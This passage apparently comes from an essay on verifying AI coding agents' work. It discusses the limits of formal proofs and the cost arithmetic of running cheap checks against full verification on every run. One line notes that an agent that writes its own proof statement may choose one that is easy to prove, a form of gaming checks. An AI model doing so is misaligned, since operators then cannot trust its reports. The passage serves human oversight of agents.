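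Proving one property of a system doesn't establish its other properties. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs for the seL4 kernel, has verified the kernel in stages for AArch64, a common type of processor. In 2024 it proved that the kernel follows its specification, in 2025 that applications can't change data without permission, and in August 2026 that they can't learn information without permission. All these proofs rest on a published list of assumptions.

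A bug can also lie outside the part that the proof covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that its makers had proved correct with the proof assistant Lean. The proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, and the fuzzer found a memory error there. Proofs about compiled code leave fewer such gaps, but they still depend on a correct model of the processor and the operating system.

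In *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), two verification specialists discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code had Opus 5.5 write a formal description of one of Anthropic's software kits, which led to 16 proposed changes that fixed real bugs. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part is deciding what to prove. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

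The proof assistant checks the proof, so an operator doesn't need to read 600,000 lines of it. But somebody should read the statement being proved and its assumptions. If the agent wrote that statement, it may have chosen one that is easy to prove, just as an agent's own tests can miss its own mistakes.

### When it pays to verify every run

The example from the first section can show when full verification is worth its price. Of 1,000 runs, 50 fail silently, and a cheap check flags 30 of those and 47.5 healthy runs. Suppose the check costs $0.01 per run, and full verification costs $5 per run and catches 95% of the failures it examines. (These prices and rates are invented.)

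| | Cost | Failures caught | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify nothing | $0 | 0 | 50 |
| Verify only the flagged runs | $10 + 77.5 × $5 ≈ $398 | 30 × 0.95 = 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Verify every run | 1,000 × $5 = $5,000 | 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 | 2.5 |

Verifying every run costs about $4,602 more and catches 19 more failures, or about $242 per extra failure caught. The cost is high because only about one in 46 of the runs that passed the cheap check is a failure. Verification also misses one failure in 20, so catching one takes about 49 verifications at $5 each.

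The best choice depends on how much a missed failure costs:

- Below about $14, verification isn't worth it at all, because each failure caught among the flagged runs costs $398 / 28.5 ≈ $14.
- Between $14 and $242, it pays to verify only the flagged runs.
- Above $242, it pays to verify every run.

Verifying every run costs $5,000 and catches 47.5 failures, an average of $105 per failure caught. Comparing this average with the cost of a missed failure can mislead, because it leaves out the option of verifying only the flagged runs. If a missed failure costs $150, the total cost, including damage from missed failures, is $7,500 for verifying nothing, $5,375 for verifying everything and $3,623 for verifying only the flagged runs.

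In general, let *p* be the share of runs that fail silently, *d* and *f* the cheap check's detection and false alarm rates, and *q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f* the share of runs it flags. If the cheap check costs *c* per run, and verification costs *v* and catches a share *r* of failures, each extra failure caught costs

[*v*(1 − *q*) − *c*] / [*rp*(1 − *d*)].

With the numbers above, this is (5 × 0.9225 − 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4) ≈ $242. The threshold falls almost in proportion to the price of verification:

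| Verification per run | Verifying flagged runs pays if a missed failure costs more than | Verifying every run pays if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $136 | $2,427 |
| $5 | $14 | $242 |
| $0.50 | $1.71 | $24 |
| $0.05 | $0.49 | $1.90 |

Once verification costs less than about 1.1 cents, the cheap check no longer saves money, and the operator can drop it and verify everything.

Prices could fall that far for some tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification when AI translated material from Rocq to Lean and proved the translations correct. If the $5 price fell by the same factor, it would be 1.4 cents, and the threshold for verifying every run would be about 17 cents. In that project, however, people wrote one definition of a correct translation that applied to every item. If somebody has to spend an hour, at $60, writing new conditions for each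 run, verification costs $65 per run and the threshold rises to about $3,155. A cheaper proof could remove at most $5 of the $65.

The threshold also rises as the agent improves, because the same verification routine then costs more for each failure it finds. At the original prices, each extra failure caught costs about $55 if 200 of 1,000 runs fail silently, and about $1,240 if only 10 do.

The cheap check also has to be able to detect the kind of failure that occurs. If all 50 failures were insecure repairs like those Bai and colleagues found, a change check would flag none of them, and verifying the flagged runs would waste money. The remaining options would be to verify every run, at $105 per failure caught, or none.

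These calculations assume that verification never rejects correct work. Occasional false rejections may do little harm if the agent gets another attempt. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, about 98% still passed the tests after the agent revised them.

Missed failures can do more harm than they first seem to, because later work may build on them. In the same experiment, requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code with an unnoticed mistake than on the developers' own code. If ten later requests each fail 10 points more often, one missed failure causes one more failure on average. It therefore makes sense to verify the early steps of a long project more thoroughly than the last ones. Telling the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed raised the share of completed series from 51% to 59%.

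The stakes usually differ between runs, too, so an operator doesn't have to choose one policy for all of them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs involve payments, where a missed failure costs $1,000, and in the other 900 it costs $50. If both groups fail equally often, the totals, including the damage from missed failures, are:

| Policy | Verification and checks | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify only flagged runs | $398 | $3,118 | $3,515 |
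| Verify every run | $5,000 | $363 | $5,363 |
| Verify every payment run and the flagged runs among the rest | $858 | $1,218 | $2,075 |
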